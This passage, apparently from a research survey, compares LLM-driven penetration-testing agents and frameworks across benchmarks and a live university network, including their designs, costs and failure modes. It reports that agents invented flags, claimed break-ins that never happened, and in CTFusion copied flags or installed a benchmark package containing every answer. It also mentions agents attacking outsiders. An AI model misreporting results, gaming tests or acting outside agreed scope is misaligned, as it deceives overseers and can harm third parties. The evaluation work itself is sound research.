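The least useful scores come from tests in which somebody else has already done the hard part. Multiple-choice questions include the right answer, CIPHER's test corrects the course of the attack after every mistake, and the patching tasks start with a known bug. In the first round of CyberGym-E2E, which covered five combinations of model and agent program, the correlation between patching scores and end-to-end success was only 0.04. GPT-5.2-Codex had the lowest patching score, 58.5%, but completed slightly more end-to-end tasks than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the highest.

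End-to-end success correlated at 0.98 with how often the agent found and triggered a bug by itself. Some of this correlation is automatic, since an agent cannot complete the task without triggering a bug, and five combinations are a small sample. But it fits the results from PentestEval. A single-task score predicts automation best if it measures the step where most runs fail and the agent works from its own earlier output. The hardest step also changes as models improve, so a score that was informative for GPT-4o may no longer distinguish between the models of late 2026.

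Help from a person can also make a single-task score misleading. He and colleagues report that an autonomous agent completed 21% of AutoPenBench tasks, while a human-assisted version completed 64%. The assisted figure is useful to a team that plans to have an expert work with the agent, but it would greatly overstate what the agent could do alone.

Difficult tasks that require several linked discoveries are more promising as an early sign. On Irregular's private set of expert-level tasks, some of which require chaining several vulnerabilities, the leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn, when they were still unreliable over long operations. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step range. One case can't establish a rule, but progress on the hard tasks did come before progress on the range.

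Many models fail even at short attack chains. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* tests agents on 100 private web applications without giving them source code or hints. A solution counts only if the agent proves all four stages of an attack. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in November 2026, with 22 out of 100. If the stages were independent and equally hard, an agent that passed each one 68% of the time would get about the same score.

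Some specialists have more useful scores. PrivEsc-LLM carried out whole privilege escalations by itself and had to deal with its own mistakes, so its success rate of more than 90% is reasonable evidence that it can automate that phase on similar machines. That rate is not evidence that an agent could get into the machine to begin with, or could make use of administrator access afterwards.

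## Do frameworks still help as the underlying models improve?

PentestGPT introduced its task tree for GPT-4, which lost track of earlier results and focused too much on its latest finding. Newer models have these problems less often, and AISI's general agents now complete whole cyber ranges with little structure around them. Frameworks may therefore lose value with each new model, or they may add something that better models still lack, such as a reliable record of a long operation. Researchers can test this by running the same frameworks with weaker and stronger models, or by comparing a framework with a plain agent that uses the same model.

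### Five frameworks with four models

Deng and colleagues ran PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot and Cochise with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. They gave each combination three tries and reported the best. On the XBOW web challenges, the five systems solved between 27% and 39% with GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The weakest system with GPT-5 did slightly better than the strongest with GPT-4o. VulnBot, the strongest with GPT-4o, gained only 6 percentage points from the upgrade, while PentestGPT, the weakest, gained 15.

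How much the systems converged depends on the measure. Deng and colleagues divide the spread by the lowest score, which gives a fall from 44% to 22.5%. In percentage points, the spread fell only from 12 to 9. It did not narrow further when they later ran four of the systems (all but Cochise) with GPT-5.2. Those scores were 9 points apart, or 11 with extended reasoning switched on.

They explain the convergence by the model weaknesses that each framework was designed to correct. PentestGPT condenses tool output because GPT-4 had a small context window. Teams of agents with separate roles help a model that follows long instructions badly, and retrieved tool manuals help one that lacks knowledge of the tools. GPT-5 needs less of this support, so frameworks that provide it are less useful.

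### Missing capability and poor navigation

To see what still goes wrong, two of the researchers independently sorted 200 failed runs, 40 from each system. In 42% of them, the agent lacked a capability. It had usually chosen a sound attack but did not have the right tool, wrote the command incorrectly or misread the output. In the other 58%, the agent had already used suitable tools successfully in the same run but navigated the operation poorly. Some of these agents forgot login details they had discovered (18% of all failures) or committed to one path before looking for easier ones (16%). Others kept exploring without ever attacking (12%), or completed separate stages but failed to link them (12%).

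The main cause of failure depends on the length of the task. On the short XBOW challenges, 68% of failures came from missing capabilities. On GOAD, where an attack runs through several Windows machines, 79% came from poor navigation. Better tools can therefore greatly raise a framework's score on short challenges without getting it much further through a network.

Deng and colleagues tested the capability category by giving PentestGPT the tool documentation it lacked, which raised its XBOW score from 27% to 38%. Their claim that navigation failures hardly depend on the model is less well supported, because better models evidently navigated better, though progress was slow. With GPT-4o, four of the five systems took over no GOAD hosts. With GPT-5, each of those four took over one host, and with GPT-5.2 and extended reasoning, two of them took over two.

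### PentestGPT v2's difficulty index

An experienced tester who has failed five times on one path will usually try another. Deng and colleagues think agents navigate badly because they have no such sense of how hard a path is, and they built PentestGPT v2 to supply one. It is a single agent with 38 security tools, a database of findings outside the context window and a search tree whose branches are possible lines of attack. The program scores the difficulty of each branch from 0 to 1:

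difficulty = 0.3*H* + 0.3(1 − *E*) + 0.2*C* + 0.2(1 − *S*)

- *H* is the model's estimate of the steps remaining, rescaled so that the shortest open branch gets 0 and the longest gets 1.
- *E* is the strength of the evidence, averaged along the branch. A working login counts as 1.0, a confirmed weakness with a public exploit as 0.8, a software version with known flaws as 0.5 and a guess as 0.3.
- *C* is the share of the context window in use.
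- *S* is the success rate on the branch so far, smoothed so that one early failure does not reduce it to zero.

Rescaling *H* compensates for the model's inaccurate distance estimates. In a pilot study of 50 runs, these estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average, but the model ranked the branches fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71.

The agent attacks if the difficulty is below 0.3 and gathers more information if it is above 0.6. Between those values, the model decides which to do. The program abandons a branch that still scores above 0.8 after three attempts.

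Suppose one branch has the fewest steps left (*H* = 0) and a confirmed weakness (*E* = 0.8), and the context window is 30% full (*C* = 0.3). Both actions so far have succeeded, so the usual smoothing formula, (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2), gives *S* = 0.75. The difficulty is 0 + 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.17, so the agent attacks.

If the longest branch (*H* = 1) is based on a guess (*E* = 0.3), the window is 70% full (*C* = 0.7), and all three attempts have failed (*S* = 0.2), the difficulty is 0.30 + 0.21 + 0.14 + 0.16 = 0.81. The program then abandons the branch.

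The second branch is about as bad as a branch can be after three attempts, yet it only just exceeds the cut-off. Since even a guess counts as 0.3, the terms for distance, evidence and success can add up to at most 0.71, so no branch can score above 0.8 unless the context window is more than 45% full. This part of the framework therefore also depends on the model. The same history would fill less of a much larger window, and the program would abandon fewer branches unless its developers retuned it.

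The index still changed how the agent searched. On the 13 practice machines from the original PentestGPT benchmark, PentestGPT v2 explored 7.8 branches per machine and abandoned 4.2 of them, while the original explored 3.2. V2 changed direction after 5.1 steps on average, compared with 12.4 for the original. On one hard machine, the original failed 47 times to crack a password and never returned to a clue that offered another way in. V2 gave up on cracking after repeated failures and found the other route.

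The agent failed on a machine called PlayerTwo, which uses a custom network protocol with no public documentation. It correctly identified the service, failed three times and abandoned it. The index cannot distinguish a hopeless path from one that needs an original idea, because both look long, poorly supported and unsuccessful.

### PentestGPT v2's results

Deng and colleagues started with an agent that had only a shell and added the parts of PentestGPT v2 one at a time. The table shows the results with GPT-5.2 and extended reasoning, and the last row gives the range for the four older frameworks with the same model.

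| System | XBOW challenges | Practice machines (13) | GOAD hosts (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent with a shell | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With the tools added | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With the difficulty index and search tree added | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With the memory added (full system) | 85% | 12 | 4 |
| Four older frameworks | 50–61% | 7–9 | 1–2 |

The plain agent did about as well as the older frameworks, and on XBOW it beat two of the four. By the time of GPT-5.2, the older frameworks' structure had largely stopped helping. The new framework's structure, however, added 31 points to the same model's XBOW score and doubled the number of GOAD hosts it compromised.

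The tools made the largest difference on XBOW and none on GOAD, as the classification of failures would predict. But GOAD has only five hosts, and the gain attributed to the index and to the memory is one host each. Both were also added after the tools, so neither was tested without the tools.

Deng and colleagues built PentestGPT v2 and ran the comparison themselves. They used the older frameworks with their original tools and default settings, so PentestGPT v2's lead over them reflects both better tools and better planning. They also tuned some of the design on other copies of GOAD. In one such study, accuracy dropped from 94% to 78% when the context window was 60% full, so they chose to start compressing the context at 40%. That study used GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. Newer models may handle a full window better, in which case the memory also partly corrects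 a temporary weakness.

In a live 2025 competition that its developers did not design, PentestGPT v2 with Claude Opus 4.1 compromised 10 of 13 newly released machines and finished in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. It succeeded on all eight easy and medium machines, two of the three hard ones and neither of the two in the highest category. Nobody had published solutions, so the model could not have memorised them. However, no plain agent took part for comparison.

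PentestGPT v2 soon lost its lead on GOAD. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) describe a new version of their framework with only 630 lines of code. A planner keeps the task list and hands each task to an executor with a fresh context. With either Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3 Flash, it took over all three GOAD domains, the groups of accounts and machines that make up the network, in three of five runs. PentestGPT v2 never took over the machine that controls the main domain. Opus 4.7 is newer than any model PentestGPT v2 used, but Gemini 3 Flash is the model with which an earlier Cochise took over only two hosts in the tests by Deng and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two teams' versions and settings differed, but it suggests that a framework's score can depend heavily on who runs it.

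### Thirteen frameworks against two coding agents

Peng and colleagues compared 13 open-source frameworks with two plain coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, all running on DeepSeek v3.2. Each system attempted each of 22 XBOW challenges twice. Each successful attempt earned 2 points on an easy challenge, 3 on a medium one and 5 on a hard one, for a maximum of 130.

With minimal instructions, Kimi CLI scored 72 and Claude Code 69. Only four frameworks did better, and the best, CTFSOLVER, scored 88. VulnBot scored 27, and a version of PentestGPT that other developers had adapted to run unattended scored 18.

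Two of the frameworks are built on coding agents that were also tested alone, so the effect of the framework can be compared more closely. XBow-Competition adds longer instructions and a knowledge base to Kimi CLI and scored 77, five points more than Kimi CLI alone. Tinyctfer adds its own structure to Claude Code and scored 68, one point less than Claude Code alone. Tinyctfer makes the model write a Python script to test each idea, whereas Claude Code alone can send a single command and read the reply. Each test therefore takes longer and can fail in more ways.

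Many of the other frameworks had engineering faults. H-Pentest's three supervisors sometimes gave the agent conflicting advice, and the framework condenses the history after just 6,400 tokens. CHYing keeps only the last ten messages when it shortens its context, and its developers never connected its tool for recording findings to any agent. Tinyctfer's model often wrote notes but read them back in only two runs. These faults explain low scores, so the scores don't show that planning or memory is useless.

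The two best frameworks avoid such problems in different ways. CTFSOLVER sends one agent to explore the site, then has several independent agents follow up its suggestions in parallel, so they seldom need to communicate. LuaN1ao's agents share a graph of tasks and another of established findings. LuaN1ao did best on the hard challenges, scoring 15 of 40 points, while each coding agent scored 5. But each success on a hard challenge is worth 5 points, so LuaN1ao had only three successful attempts and each coding agent had one.

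Most frameworks gained little from retrieval. Without it, three of the six did clearly better, a fourth gained one point, and CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition lost 4 and 6 points. Cruiser improved the most. Its agent had relied too heavily on example passwords from the knowledge base and often got stuck at the login page. Without them, it worked out the right password by itself. LuaN1ao's agents used retrieval in only half of their runs, and then usually just once. Some of the smaller changes amount to only two or three successful attempts and could be due to chance.

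Long tasks remained difficult. On a challenge that requires exploiting several weaknesses in sequence, 83.3% of runs stalled before completing the chain. SickHackShark, one of the frameworks that completed it, adds its notes to the model's input at every step, so the model does not have to look them up.

Eight of the 13 frameworks also reported an invented flag at least once, often after mistaking similar-looking text for the real one. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 made the same kind of error when Peng and colleagues used them as backbone models. A competition's scoring system rejects a false flag, but in a real test the agent may stop early and report a break-in that never happened. An independent check of its results is therefore useful even with a strong model.

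With stronger models, the more elaborate framework did not reliably outperform the simpler one. CTFSOLVER's lead over XBow-Competition shrank from 11 points to 7 with Claude Opus 4.6, and CTFSOLVER trailed by 10 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Part of the reason was CTFSOLVER's limit on the number of rounds, which can keep a weak model from wandering but can also stop a strong one just before it succeeds. On one challenge, the framework stopped Gemini after it had found the weakness and the place to attack.

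### Higher consistency at the same peak

Structure can also make an agent more reliable without letting it solve anything new. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) built three agents with GPT-5 and ran each three times on 30 XBOW challenges. The simplest was a lone executor. The second added an evaluator, which reviews each action before the executor carries it out, and the third added a planner, which explores the target and writes a plan of attack. The researchers also ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, but only once per challenge because of usage limits.

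| System | Solved at least once | Solved in all three runs | Successful runs | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 19 of 30 | 12 | 45 of 90 | $0.90 | 5.6 minutes |
| Executor and evaluator | 19 of 30 | 14 | 50 of 90 | $0.64 | 13.3 minutes |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | 19 of 30 | 16 | 53 of 90 | $0.59 | 15.4 minutes |
| Claude Code | 19 of 30 | – | 19 of 30 | $1.26 | 4.7 minutes |

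The planner and evaluator cut the average cost by 34% and raised the number of challenges solved every time from 12 to 16, but the total number solved stayed at 19. Much of the saving came from failed runs. The lone executor tended to drift into plausible but irrelevant searches until it reached the 50-step limit, while the version with a planner more often detected that its plan had failed and stopped. The model mattered far more for the total number solved, since the executor solved only 9 challenges with the older GPT-4.1.

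Claude Code solved 19 challenges with one try at each, while the other systems had three, so its result is stronger than it looks. It succeeded in 63% of runs, against 59% for the full GPT-5 system. That gap is well within chance for only 30 runs, and the models differed, but there is no sign that the system with the hand-built structure solved more.

The planner identified the weakness in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the executor exploited all but four of those, so recognising the weakness was the main obstacle. Some failures were due to missing tools. None of the agents had a browser, which they needed to exploit cross-site scripting, and the GPT-5 agents could not send the simultaneous requests that a race condition requires. Bouchari and colleagues take the shared limit of 19 solved challenges as a sign of fundamental weaknesses in how language models reason about security. That seems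 too strong, given the missing tools and PentestGPT v2's success on up to 91% of the full XBOW set with Opus 4.5.

*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gain in reliability from a very different design. Its framework, CHECKMATE, uses ordinary software, a classical planner, to plan from a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action is possible, and effects, which become true afterwards. If a scan identifies a web application, for example, that fact is an effect of the scan and a precondition for every test written for that application.

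At each turn, CHECKMATE's planner lists the possible actions, and a language model picks one. An agent carries it out, and the results go back to the planner as new facts, with a language model translating any output that has no fixed format. CHECKMATE fills in the effects of each action after it is carried out. Traditional planners require every effect to be specified in advance, which is impossible when a scan's results can't be predicted. The planner also tracks what the agent has already tried, so the model doesn't have to.

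Wang and colleagues first ran existing systems on 120 simulated targets. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 easily beat PentestGPT, PentestAgent and two other frameworks, which rarely got further than obtaining an exploit. CHECKMATE then improved on Claude Code's success rate by more than 20% and gained a working shell on 88% of the targets. On 20 targets that both could solve, CHECKMATE cost $0.68 and took 7.75 minutes on average, less than half of what Claude Code needed. In a stability test, it succeeded on all three attempts at every task, while Claude Code did so on 75% of the tasks.

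The extra structure nearly tripled the running time of Bouchari and colleagues' GPT-5 agents but cut CHECKMATE's by more than half. The GPT-5 agents have an evaluator that makes an additional language model call before every action. CHECKMATE's planner is ordinary code, which runs quickly and replaces reasoning that the model would otherwise have to write out.

The test targets suited CHECKMATE, since each contained a known vulnerability in a single application and CHECKMATE has many ready-made actions for such cases. As with Incalmo, part of the gain comes from security knowledge that people wrote in beforehand. Wang and colleagues also gave Claude Code similar material through retrieval and, separately, had it keep a structured planning file. Both changes made it more efficient, though less so than CHECKMATE.

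The choice of plain agent also affected the results. With OpenInterpreter instead of Claude Code as the agent program, Sonnet 4.5 did not confirm an exploitable weakness on any target. Claude Code is better at detecting that a command has stalled and switching to something else. A commercial coding agent may need no security framework partly because its developers have already built in the general structure it needs.

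### ARTEMIS on a live network

All of these tests used practice targets. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested agents on a working university network of about 8,000 machines, alongside ten paid professionals. The paper's own framework, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor that writes instructions for sub-agents and runs several at once. A separate module checks whether each finding is relevant and reproducible before ARTEMIS submits it.

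ARTEMIS ran once with GPT-5 throughout and once with a mixture of models. The score for each weakness rises with its severity and with the skill needed to find and exploit it.

| Participant | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixture of models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

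The mixed version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The three systems with GPT-5 show the effect of structure more clearly, because they share a model. ARTEMIS outscored half of the professionals, Codex outscored two, and CyAgent came last.

The same structure made almost no difference on Cybench, a set of professional competition tasks. ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of them with GPT-5 and CyAgent solved 45.9%, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They did not expect ARTEMIS to help much with short tasks on a single machine, because it adds no security knowledge to the model. Testing only on short challenges would have suggested that the framework doesn't help.

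Much of the advantage on the live network came from persistence. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, while ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, of which the first 10 counted. ARTEMIS can run this long because it works in sessions, summarising its progress at the end of each one, clearing the context and resuming from the summary. It also followed up several leads at once, running up to eight sub-agents in parallel. One professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it, a lapse ARTEMIS avoids by sending a sub-agent straight away.

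A framework's structure can also hinder an agent. Incalmo, which had beaten a plain agent on its developers' own networks, found nothing here because its fixed plan of tasks stalled during early reconnaissance. Even with its checking module, ARTEMIS reported more false positives than most of the professionals. In one case it treated a return to the login page as a successful login.

ARTEMIS also missed weaknesses that people found. When Lin and colleagues gave it hints about four of them, it found each one at least once, so it could carry out the attacks but had not recognised the opportunities. The planner that Bouchari and colleagues tested had the same difficulty, and neither framework gave its model much help in recognising opportunities.

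Each configuration ran only once, on one network, and the team that built ARTEMIS also devised the scoring. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. This gave ARTEMIS time to persist, which a real defender might not have allowed.

### Which kinds of structure still pay

Researchers have studied the same question for longer in software engineering. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33.6% to 53.6% of a set of programming problems, depending on the program around it. With Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was 73.2% to 77.6%. The second comparison covers fewer programs, and high scores leave less room for differences, but a drop in the gap from 20 points to about 4 is hard to dismiss. The survey also finds that complicated programs do not reliably outperform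 simple ones.

Similar average scores can hide real differences between agent programs. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines several programs on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Choosing the best program for each task in hindsight would have raised both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 to 100%. This overstates the benefit because it also counts lucky runs, but it suggests that the same model solves different tasks with different programs. A red team may therefore gain more from running two dissimilar systems than from perfecting one.

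In penetration testing, the parts of frameworks that reason for the model or restrict how it acts have lost the most value. Separate roles, general reference documents and compulsory scripts helped the models of 2025 and 2026 little, and sometimes did harm. Tools such as browsers are still worth adding because reasoning can't replace them, although GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra now build some of their own tools.

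Keeping the state of an operation outside the model has held up better. PentestGPT v2's database, LuaN1ao's graphs and CHECKMATE's planner all do this, and they help mainly on long tasks or in repeated runs. Happe and Cito found in pilot runs that mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program without this kind of long-term planning, could break into GOAD but got no further. But they tried it with only one model, and they expect agents to need less structure as models improve. ARTEMIS's sessions may already be unnecessary, since general agents can now compress their own history and GPT-6.2 Astra works for 15 hours in AISI's simple scaffold.

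Some reasons for keeping a framework depend little on how capable the best models are. Happe and Cito point out that organisations with private data may need small models, which still benefit from explicit structure. A framework can also log the model's actions and keep them within the agreed scope. Cochise runs on a different machine from the one it launches attacks from, so the agent can't alter its own code or logs. Given the incidents in which capable agents attacked outsiders, this control may be the best reason to keep some structure.

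Controlled comparisons of planning software stop at models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, so whether it still saves money with the strongest models is unknown. GPT-6.2 Astra already solves the Zero Energy range every time, so a planner could only reduce the cost or time. Running the model on that range with and without a planner would show whether it does.

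## Do specialists hold up outside what they were built for?

PentestGPT v2's external memory can help on almost any long operation, but some frameworks have features that suit only one kind of target. Cochise, for example, has built-in techniques for stealing and reusing Windows credentials, which are little help against an ordinary website. Deng and colleagues ran Cochise and four other frameworks on targets inside and outside Cochise's domain, so their results show what it gains and loses by specializing.

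### Cochise and AutoPT on the same three tests

The table gives each framework's lowest and highest result with the four backbone models in Deng and colleagues' experiment.

| Framework | XBOW web challenges | Practice machines (13) | GOAD hosts (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochise | 34–43% | 4 | 1–2 |
| VulnBot | 39–46% | 6–8 | 0–1 |
| PentestAgent | 34–49% | 6–7 | 0–1 |
| PentestGPT | 27–42% | 5–7 | 0–1 |
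| AutoPT | 28–40% | 4–7 | 0–1 |

Cochise took over more hosts than the others on GOAD, the Windows network, with every model. It took over one with GPT-4o, while the others took none, and two with each of the newer models, while the others took at most one. On XBOW, it solved fewer challenges than VulnBot and more than AutoPT with all four models.

The heaviest loss was on the practice machines. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 let each of the other frameworks take over one to three more machines, but Cochise took over four machines with either model, so a better model did not make up for unsuitable structure. The structure may be unsuitable because Cochise's developers designed it for an attacker who is already inside a company network, whereas an attacker has to break into these machines from outside.

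The gain on GOAD is only one host, and it may not last, since a plain agent with GPT-5.2 also took over two hosts. Deng and colleagues left Cochise out of their GPT-5.2 tests because they considered the comparison uneven for such a specialised design, so it is unclear whether Cochise would have kept its lead with the same model.

The same table includes a second specialist, AutoPT, which He and colleagues class as a web-testing framework. They report that AutoPT, which uses a state machine (a fixed set of phases with rules for moving between them), completed 41% of tasks in its own evaluation, against 22% for a simple agent loop. Yet on XBOW, which consists entirely of web challenges, AutoPT came last with three of the four models and second to last with GPT-4o. Deng and colleagues ran it with default settings, which may have held it back, but its focus on web testing brought no visible advantage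 on a test chosen by another team.

Web applications may be too broad a speciality. AWE clearly outperformed a general framework on only one class of web vulnerability, cross-site scripting.

### When the target suits a specialist

He et al. think developers can build a good specialist when the agent can observe the state of the attack, a program can check success exactly, and the work follows a regular pattern. Privilege escalation on a single machine meets all three conditions. An agent with an ordinary account can list most of what matters, such as installed programs and file permissions. A program can check whether the agent has become administrator, and the same kinds of misconfiguration recur on many machines.

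A company network is harder to describe in advance, because every captured account can lead to more machines and accounts. Success is also less clearly defined. Deng and colleagues counted the hosts that Cochise took over on GOAD, while Happe and Cito counted domains when they tested a later version, so the two results are hard to compare even though the framework and network are the same.

In web testing, a program can check whether a script ran in a browser, but it cannot easily tell whether a user who opened a record was supposed to see it, because that depends on what the application's owner intended.

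These conditions also make a specialist easier to build and to score, which may be why the survey by He and colleagues found more dedicated systems for privilege escalation than for any other domain. The number of systems is therefore weak evidence that specialisation works better there. The survey found only one dedicated system each for wireless networks and embedded devices, which is too few to judge how well specialisation works in those domains.

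### Four ways to specialise, and how each one fails

He et al. identify four mechanisms that recur in specialised frameworks, and privilege escalation is the only domain where developers have used all four.

One approach is to record the state of the attack in a formal language. ChainReactor, which contains no language model, records facts about a machine's configuration and gives them to a classical planner, which searches for a sequence of permitted actions that ends in administrator access. On rented cloud machines, it rediscovered 16 known sequences and found some that nobody had reported. This kind of search is systematic and does not lose earlier findings. However, the planner can use only the facts and actions its developers provided for, so it cannot find unfamiliar kinds of vulnerability. Incalmo, with its fixed set of tasks, had a similar problem on the live university network.

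Developers can also give a system domain knowledge. Perses combines several small models with a knowledge base of known misconfigurations, indexed by program, and succeeded in 87.5% of its privilege-escalation tests on the FreeBSD operating system without using a leading model. Such a knowledge base works well when the weaknesses come from a known list, but an agent supplied with knowledge of injection attacks may be no better than any other at finding faulty access rules. PrivEsc-LLM, whose knowledge is in its weights, mostly failed on the one family of weaknesses its developers had withheld from training. An unsuitable knowledge base can also do harm, since Peng and colleagues found that several frameworks performed better without their knowledge bases.

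An agent must also be able to find the right entry in its knowledge base. PentestAgent, a framework with separate agents for reconnaissance, planning and execution, looks up attacks by application name. *PentestAgent* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the framework sometimes recognised a web server but missed a vulnerable component running on it. The planner then searches under the wrong name and may never retrieve the relevant attack, even if the knowledge base contains it.

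A third mechanism restricts what the agent can do. This prevents invented commands and saves tokens, but the agent cannot do anything the developers left out. Allowing only a short list of attacks narrows the agent's range by design, while checking the form of its commands can improve reliability with little loss of range. For example, STRIATUM-CTF, an agent for capture-the-flag contests, checks that each proposed action has a valid form before running it, but does not limit the agent to one class of attack. It solved 86.7% of 15 problems and then came first among 22 teams in a live university competition.

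Finally, a framework can check success itself, as AWE does with a real browser. This removes many false positives and gives reward training a reliable signal. But the check detects only the outcome it was written for. A browser test for cross-site scripting, for example, does not show whether an agent has reached another customer's data. He et al. consider designing these checks a main obstacle to extending reward training to new domains.

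### PentestAgent's scores

Success rates from different papers are a poor guide to how well specialists transfer. For example, He et al. report that PentestAgent scored 74.2% on its developers' own test set but 21% on AutoPenBench, and they attribute the 53-point difference to the choice of benchmark.

The 21% figure is doubtful because He and colleagues' survey elsewhere gives it as the score of the autonomous agent in the AutoPenBench paper, and Shen and colleagues do not cite AutoPenBench. Other tests better support the general point. PentestAgent solved 34% to 49% of the XBOW challenges in the table above, and it succeeded in only 3% of Yang and colleagues' end-to-end runs.

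Shen and colleagues' own test was well suited to their framework, PentestAgent. They rated 50 of the 67 targets easy to exploit. Most of the targets reproduce a particular published vulnerability, and PentestAgent searches the internet for published attacks. They also switched off the other network services on the target machine, so PentestAgent had little to sort through during reconnaissance. With GPT-4, it scored 74.2% under these conditions. It gained initial access to six of 11 machines from the training site HackTheBox, where nine of the 11 were easy.

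Looking up a published attack is a legitimate part of a tester's job, so the 74.2% measures something useful, but it doesn't measure how PentestAgent would do against an undocumented weakness.

In a comparison by He and colleagues, general systems scored 15–24% on shared tests and 74–92% on tests their developers had designed, while domain specialists scored 60–96% on their own tests. The specialists' high scores don't show that specialisation helps, since general systems do just as well on tests of their own. The gap between shared and private tests is also less consistent than these ranges imply, because the comparison leaves out xOffense, the fine-tuned model in a multi-agent framework. He and colleagues elsewhere report that it scored 72.7% on AutoPenBench, a shared test.

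Even a shared test may not show which system is better. In published results on the NYU set of university challenges, the multi-agent D-CIPHER scored 19.0% and the single agent EnIGMA 13.5%. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) ran both on 180 challenges from that set with three models and got the opposite order, with EnIGMA averaging 16.3% and D-CIPHER 12.6%. It also repaired or removed faulty challenges and limited each attempt to about $3, and either change could have affected the ranking. Specialists and generalists therefore need to be compared under the same conditions, preferably by someone other than their developers.

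### Looked-up answers and remembered ones

A system may also score well because it had access to the answers. The figures that He and colleagues give, 71 recalled flags and a 29% fall in success, come from *CTFusion*, but that paper describes two separate experiments, and the 71 cases did not involve recall.

Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, and its success rate on the university challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating. In 63, the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it followed a published solution. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained every flag. Going by the percentages, search raised the number of solved challenges across the three models from 68 to 130. That increase of 62 is close to the number of copied flags, so copying could account for most of the improvement,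 although some copied flags may have been for challenges the agent could have solved anyway.

The 29% comes from the other experiment, which used D-CIPHER without web search. Lee and colleagues told the agent not to use prior knowledge of the challenge and to rely on its own reasoning. With two models, the number of solutions fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, or from 13.6% to 9.7%. That is a fall of 3.9 percentage points, and 29% is the relative change. (One of He and colleagues' charts gives it as 29 points, which is impossible from a starting score of 13.6%.)

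Lee and colleagues think much of the lost success probably came from remembered solutions, but the experiment is only rough evidence for this. An instruction cannot erase what a model has learned, so the agent may still have recalled some solutions. But the instruction also ruled out any "pre-trained knowledge", which may have discouraged the agent from using ordinary security skills. The difference is only 14 solutions, so chance could have played a part.

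They also entered the agents in five live competitions with previously unpublished challenges. The average success rate was 6.3%, compared with 14.4% on the older set. Official competition ratings suggest the two sets are broadly similar in difficulty, but the ratings are coarse, and Lee and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of memorisation. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, so old challenges may still be useful for ranking general models, even if they overstate each model's ability.

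Specialist models carry an additional risk because their developers often train them on write-ups from the same competitions that supply the tests. He and colleagues warn that a model can benefit from knowing the format even when it has not seen the particular challenge. As a precaution, CIPHER's developers tested it on write-ups published after its training data ended, and Deng and colleagues kept competition write-ups and walkthroughs out of PentestGPT v2's knowledge base.

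A researcher can also check individual successes. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that existing tools for detecting memorisation examine statistics for a whole benchmark, so they cannot judge a single solution. It recommends examining the record of the agent's actions, which would show whether the agent got the flag by attacking the target or by downloading the flag.

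### 400 runs against one target

Differences between specialists and generalists are often small enough for luck to matter. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, measured how much results vary by having four models each attack the same machine 100 times. The machine had three deliberately weak services: a web application open to database injection, a remote login with a poor password and a file server open to anyone. All four models used the same agent loop, with up to 25 turns.

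The table shows the number of runs in which each model exploited all three services. The last column gives the model's chance of doing so at least once in three tries, assuming runs are independent.

| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | At least one in three tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 58% |

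He and colleagues describe this as a range of 25% to 85% across five agents and use it to show that single runs are unreliable. There were four models, not five, and the range shows how much they differed from each other, not how much any one model varied from run to run. The conclusion is still right. If Gemini and GPT-4o-mini had each made one attempt, Gemini would have come out ahead only 37% of the time (0.85 × 0.44). They would have tied 54% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini would have won the rest. Taking the best of three tries, as many papers do, shrinks the gap between their success rates from 29 points to about eight.

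An outage at Anthropic also affected the ranking by cutting short 39 of Claude's runs. The other 61 all succeeded, so Claude might well have come first without the outage. Erdem had also unintentionally left Claude at a higher temperature than the others.

Which model does best also depends on the measure. Qwen had the fewest full successes, and in 52 runs it declared the attack complete too early. But it read the login details stored on the file server in 60% of runs, compared with 2% for Gemini. A team that cared most about exposed login details could reasonably have preferred Qwen.

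With 100 runs, the margin of error for a success rate near 50% is about ten percentage points either way. Earlier studies typically used one to ten runs per model, according to Erdem. Even 100 runs against one machine show only how consistent a model is on that machine, so a test of specialisation needs many different targets as well as repeated runs.

### A test that could settle the question

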